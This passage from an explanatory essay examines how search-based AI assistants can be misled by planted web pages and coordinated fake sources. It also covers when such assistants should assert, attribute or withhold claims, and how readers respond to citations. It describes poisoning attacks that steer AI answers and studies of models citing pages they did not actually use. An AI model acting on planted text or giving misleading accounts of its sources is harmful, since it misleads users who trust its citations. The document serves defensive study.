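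OpenAI's Deep Research may already do something similar. Only three of its 748 citations (0.4%) were to users' posts, compared with 12% for Google's Gemini Deep Research. Either rate may have an unrelated cause. Sites outside the blocklist can also carry planted text.

Another common filter removes text to which a language model assigns low probability, because some older attacks used near-gibberish. It fails here because the planted comments were slightly more fluent than genuine ones, so the filter would tend to remove the genuine ones. Comparing the finished report with a clean one didn't help either, since adding a single recommendation leaves the rest almost unchanged. Having a model screen every retrieved page might work better, but it would require 33% to 61% more model calls, and the researchers didn't measure how many planted comments it would catch.

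Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one site can contribute, giving less weight to very new posts, and watching for bursts of similar posts. They didn't test these ideas. The experiments with comments make a limit per site appealing, although it would penalize a specialist site that is the only good source. Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines recognize queries that lead into data voids and pass a warning to the chatbot. This warning would apply to the whole set of results, so it could help even when no single page looks suspicious.

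### Hostile majorities and coordinated sources

Every voting guarantee depends on a limit on the number of hostile pages, and nobody supplies that limit. If six of ten retrieved pages are hostile and agree, they win the vote, and isolation then prevents the honest minority from correcting the wrong answer. Posting more articles generally helps an attacker. When Liu and colleagues put between one and 20 articles about similar invented topics on the same site, citations across the ten services rose from 24 to 128. Each number of articles was tested with a different topic, so some of that increase may have other causes.

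Obscure questions have the weakest protection. If only three pages answer a question and all agree, their answer still wins the vote after an attacker replaces one of them, but an attacker who adds four pages can outvote all three. A system could retrieve more pages to dilute the attack, but the extra pages will mostly be irrelevant.

The result also depends on what counts as one vote. The kettle pages favor the recall by 4 to 1, a lead that would survive if an attacker replaced one page. But three of the four pages share a text, so whoever wrote it controls three votes. If those three count as one vote, the lead is only 2 to 1, and replacing one vote would reverse it. The m in the formula should therefore be the number of votes the attacker can cast, however many people or sites appear to cast them.

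Removing copies deals with the identical news pages, but it misses sources that coordinate without copying. One person can invent a toy reviewer, a repair shop and a worried parent who each report different details that support the same lie. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) describes a test whose most elaborate planted pages include their own supporting evidence, such as certifications, ratings and user feedback. The agent has to work out whether that support is independent.

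This is so difficult because, as John Douceur showed in "The Sybil Attack" (2002), one party can almost always pose as many unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. Posting times and account histories give some clues, such as the sudden change of subject in the accounts that posted for $14. These clues become less useful once attackers know about them, although having to wait weeks between posts at least slows an attacker down.

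The chance of coordination also limits how much evidence agreement can provide. Suppose each honest page is right 90% of the time, and let q be the chance that, if the claim is false, someone has planted every page that the search returned. If n pages all support the claim, the likelihood ratio is

0.9ⁿ ÷ [q + (1 − q) × 0.1ⁿ]

assuming that nobody runs such a campaign for a true claim.

| Agreeing pages | No coordination | q = 2% | q = 30% |
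|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 729 | 35 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 4.8 million | 24 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 17 | 1.2 |

If there is even a 2% chance of a campaign to plant false pages, agreement among three pages is stronger evidence than agreement among ten. Ten honest sites that are each right 90% of the time usually wouldn't all agree, while planted ones can agree every time. If the chance of a campaign is 30%, as it might be for a lucrative question in a data void, agreement is weak evidence however many pages there are.

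A source that is hard to control can provide stronger evidence. If the regulator lists 95% of genuine recalls, and there is a 1% chance that a false one is listed through error or a break-in, a listing is 95 times as likely for a genuine recall as for a false one. No number of agreeing pages can provide evidence that strong once there is a 2% chance that one person wrote them all.

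## When to assert, attribute or withhold a claim

After weighing the pages it retrieved, an assistant may be 85% confident in a claim, but what it should tell the kettle's owner also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose the assistant has credence p in a claim and can either state it or leave it out. Stating it if it is false costs F, and leaving it out if it is true costs W. The expected cost is (1 − p) × F for stating it and p × W for leaving it out, so the assistant should state the claim when

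p > F ÷ (F + W)

If stating a falsehood is nine times as bad as omitting a truth, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5.

Legal standards of proof follow the same logic. In a 1982 survey by C. M. A. McCauliff, American federal judges assigned rough percentages to them, although courts usually refuse to do so.

| Standard | Example | Approximate probability | Implied F to W |
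|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Most civil claims | Over 50% | 1 to 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Confining someone to a psychiatric hospital | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90% | 9 to 1 |

William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a similar threshold for criminal cases, 10/11 or about 91%. A court applies one standard to a whole class of cases, but an assistant can set a threshold for each question based on how harmful each kind of error would be. A threshold of 0.9 is of little use, though, if the claims the assistant is 90% confident in are true only 60% of the time.

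### When a high probability isn't enough

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organizers sue one spectator, and their only evidence is these numbers. Most people think he should win, even though the probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%. If that probability were enough for him to lose, every other spectator should lose too, including the 499 who paid.

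David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered an explanation in 2012. The attendance figures would have been the same if this man had paid. A witness who says he climbed the fence may be mistaken, but probably wouldn't have said so if the man had bought a ticket. Others point to incentives. Organizers who could win in court with attendance figures alone would have no reason to keep records of who paid.

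Assertion raises the same problem. Timothy Williamson argued in 1996 that nobody should flatly tell someone that their lottery ticket lost if the only evidence is the odds against it, however long they are. He concluded that people should assert only what they know.

That is probably too strict for a system that can seldom rule out a forged page, but the lottery has a close parallel in retrieval. If manufacturers recall 2% of kettle models, an assistant that hasn't searched can be 98% confident that a given model is not under recall. That confidence clears the 0.9 threshold, but the assistant would give the same answer to every owner of a recalled kettle. A sensible extra condition is that the evidence would probably have looked different if the claim were false. A search of the regulator's list meets that condition. Without one, the assistant can truthfully say that recalls are rare and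 that it hasn't checked this model.

### What attribution commits the speaker to

The assistant has three kinds of answer available:

- It can assert the claim: "The manufacturer has recalled this kettle."
- It can attribute it: "A page under the manufacturer's name announces a recall."
- It can decline to settle the question: "I found conflicting accounts and couldn't confirm a recall."

The law of hearsay draws a similar line between asserting and attributing a claim, since it covers a statement only when a party uses it to prove that what it says is true. In *Subramaniam v. Public Prosecutor* (1956), a man on trial in Malaya for possessing ammunition said that terrorists had captured and threatened him. The trial judge excluded the threats as hearsay. The Privy Council in London disagreed, because the threats mattered for their effect on him, whether or not the terrorists meant them, so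 he had to be right only about what they had said.

An assistant that attributes a claim also vouches that the statement exists and that the named source made it. If the recall page has a 60% chance of being genuine, "the manufacturer says" has only a 60% chance of being true. The assistant can safely write "a page under the manufacturer's name says" instead, because that is accurate whether or not the page is genuine.

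If an owner asks whether a kettle is under recall and the model replies that a source says so, the owner will naturally treat the reply as evidence of a recall. Courts have the same problem with jurors. In *Shepard v. United States* (1933), a dying woman had said that her husband poisoned her. The government argued that her words at least showed she wasn't suicidal. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because no jury could hear that accusation and consider only her state of mind. Defamation law generally holds people responsible for accusations they repeat, even if they name the source. Attribution is therefore a poor excuse for passing on a rumor that a named person committed a crime.

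Leaving out the source is worse, because the owner then trusts the claim as much as they trust the assistant. Suppose the owner starts with even odds, considers the assistant right nine times in ten, and would give an anonymous forum post a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the assistant says "the recall is a hoax" without mentioning the forum, the owner's credence in the hoax rises to 90%, instead of the 55% it would reach if the assistant named the forum. The owner may also count an unnamed source twice. If they have already read a page with a likelihood ratio of 9, and the assistant then repeats its claim as if it were a separate finding, they will reach 99% using evidence from only one page.

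An answer may name its source and still leave out something important. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, give the example of an answer that recommends a product and cites a review by someone the seller pays. The review supports the recommendation, but the reader also needs to know about the payment. Their proposed audit reports an omission when the source has a relevant relationship, the answer adopts the source's claim, the relationship affects how a reader should take the claim, and the answer doesn't disclose the relationship. If any of these four conditions is unknown, the case stays unresolved. They have tested the audit only on artificial records with the judgments already filled in, so nobody yet knows how well software can make those judgments about real pages.

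### Choosing among three answers

Adding attribution changes the threshold for assertion. Suppose an attributed falsehood does less harm than an asserted one, and an attributed truth is slightly less useful than a plain one:

| Answer | Cost if the claim is false | Cost if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Assert | 9 | 0 |
| Attribute | 2 | 0.2 |
| Decline to settle | 0 | 1 |

Attributing has a lower expected loss than declining when 2(1 − p) + 0.2p < p, which means p is above 71%. Asserting has a lower expected loss than attributing only when p is above 97%. An assistant that would have asserted the claim at 90% should now attribute it.

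These figures depend heavily on the penalty of 2 for attributing a false claim. If readers treat an attributed claim almost like an asserted one, that penalty might be 6. Attribution is then the best choice only when the claim is between 88% and 94% likely to be true.

### How readers respond to citations

Experiments suggest that the higher figure is closer to the truth. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (AAAI 2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were search results relevant to the answer, and others were links chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

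Citations raised trust. The researchers report that even random ones did so, though valid ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations, by hovering over them to see the address, in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but checking may not be the cause, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. Random citations seem to have raised trust only when participants didn't check them. When participants did, their ratings averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, which isn't a significant difference.

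In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on public issues. Reference links raised trust as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid.

Other studies also find that users rarely check references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that users of every chatbot tested hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were highly satisfied even with chatbots whose references were less accurate. So attribution mainly protects the few readers who check the source. For the rest, a citation makes a false claim more believable, and software has to check the claim before they see it.

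There is some evidence on the other side. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large preregistered experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. Readers may also respond better to a plain description of the evidence than to a link. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), Łajewska and Balog asked 21 crowd workers which of two answers they trusted more, then asked again after adding accurate notes, such as one saying that an answer had no traceable origin. The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and 165 with them. The notes made it almost obvious which answer was worse, but an assistant that knows a page is doubtful can add a similar note.

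### Whether the cited page produced the sentence

A citation also suggests that the model got the sentence from the page. Researchers call a citation *correct* if the page supports the sentence, and *faithful* if the page also influenced what the model wrote. A model can answer from memory and then attach a page that seems to fit.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether six open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters answered from retrieved passages or from memory. They changed a date or other number throughout the passages and asked the question again. They took the new value as a sign that the model had used the passages, and the original value as a sign that it had relied on memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of those answers, although every passage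 now gave a different value.

The rate depends on the size of the change. For one model it was 4.6% when a date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century, which is consistent with models resisting implausible pages. In about a quarter of cases the largest model did better, giving a good attributed answer that included the passage's value, the value it remembered, and an objection that the source seemed wrong.

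Programs that check whether a passage supports a sentence did no better than chance at identifying which answers the model gave from memory. The researchers' own detector did better, but not well enough to use. If missing a bad citation is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when more than 1/(1 + c) of the flags are right, which is the same cost threshold as before. If the two errors are equally bad, that threshold is 50%, and at most 45% of the detector's flags were right.

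In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested whether they could change which passage a model cites without changing the facts. They copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary.

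The citation moved for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on a set that used other web text. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, showed no detectable improvement, and one was slightly worse on the web text. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, but could have missed a change of a couple of points. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge another explanation, that the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words, so a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it.

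van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B by copying internal activity between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. It may run separately from the process that produces the answer, though they studied one small model, mostly with a single document at a time.

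An unfaithful citation to a sound page is fairly harmless to someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true, because the page still supports the claim. But a model looking for a page to fit an answer it already has can usually find one. If it finds a supporting page for 95% of its true answers and 80% of its false ones, the presence of a citation has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

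A model's citations don't always support its claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Even at 94%, an answer with 20 citations has a 71% chance of containing at least one that doesn't support its claim, if the failures are independent.

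### Stating certainty and saying "I don't know"

An assistant could state its confidence in a claim and leave the decision to the user. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested this with 5,151 US adults, who each read a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers carried a confidence label, a percentage or source icons. Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. The indicators had small effects on trust, which unsurprisingly vanished once participants learned whether the answer was right.

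In eight interviews, people variously took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it matched its source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer.

General expressions of doubt can also make users accept fewer answers without making those users more accurate, according to earlier work described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). Li and Aral found that color-coding an answer by the model's certainty lowered trust even when some of the colors showed high certainty. Even detailed evidence may not change what people do. In a study of 26 people, *PaperTrail* (2026) found that an interface matching each claim to its evidence lowered their trust in the model but didn't significantly change how much they relied on it. An assistant should therefore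 give the specific reason for its doubt and suggest what the user can do about it, such as "this page isn't on the address printed in your manual, so call the number there."

A model can also decline to answer. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) presents a system that calculates a certainty score and includes it in the model's instructions. The experiment tested GPT-4.1 and Mistral Small 3.1 on 30 questions, each with a relevant, an incomplete and an irrelevant passage. The models answered "I don't know" 106 times with ordinary retrieval and 149 times with the best-performing version of the system. The experiment's design implies a total of 180 answers in each case, although the paper says 240.

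More abstention is an improvement only if the system abstains on the right questions. Most of these questions asked for opinions or moral judgments, where "I don't know" is often reasonable. The score is based on text similarity, so a forged recall notice could score well.

### One kettle and two users

Suppose the page under the manufacturer's name has a 60% chance of being genuine, which gave a credence of about 63% in the recall. A user who has read about the recall asks out of curiosity whether it is real, and little depends on the answer. A credence of 63% is too low to assert or attribute the claim under either set of penalties above, so the assistant should say that it found conflicting accounts and couldn't confirm a recall. If it then matches the page's domain to the one in the manual and its credence rises to 97%, it can state the recall as fact, at least under the second set of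 penalties.

The other user has filled the same kettle and is about to switch it on. If the recall is real and the assistant says nothing, boiling water could end up on someone's legs. If the recall is false and the assistant warns them, they boil water in a saucepan. If the first mistake is 100 times as bad as the second, a warning is worthwhile when

p > 1 ÷ (1 + 100)

or about 1%. The credence of 63% is far above that. The assistant still can't assert that the manufacturer has recalled the kettle, but it can say: "I haven't been able to confirm this, but a page under the manufacturer's name warns that the handle can come loose when the kettle is full. Don't use it until you've called the number in your manual." Every part of that is true even if the page is a forgery. The same costs make reassurance very demanding, since the assistant would need a credence above 99% to tell this user that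 the kettle is safe.

A 1% threshold for warnings would generally be too low. Users would stop reading the warnings if most answers carried one, and anybody could trigger a warning about a competitor's product by inventing a hazard. Any support number in a warning should come from the manual, because a forger might want the warning to send worried owners to a false number.

The precaution also has to do little harm if the claim is false. Someone who reads an unconfirmed warning about a heart drug and stops taking it could die. If stopping needlessly is half as bad as continuing to take a dangerous drug, the threshold for advising the user to stop rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 33%. Below that, the assistant can still mention the warning and tell the user to keep taking the drug until they have phoned a pharmacist.
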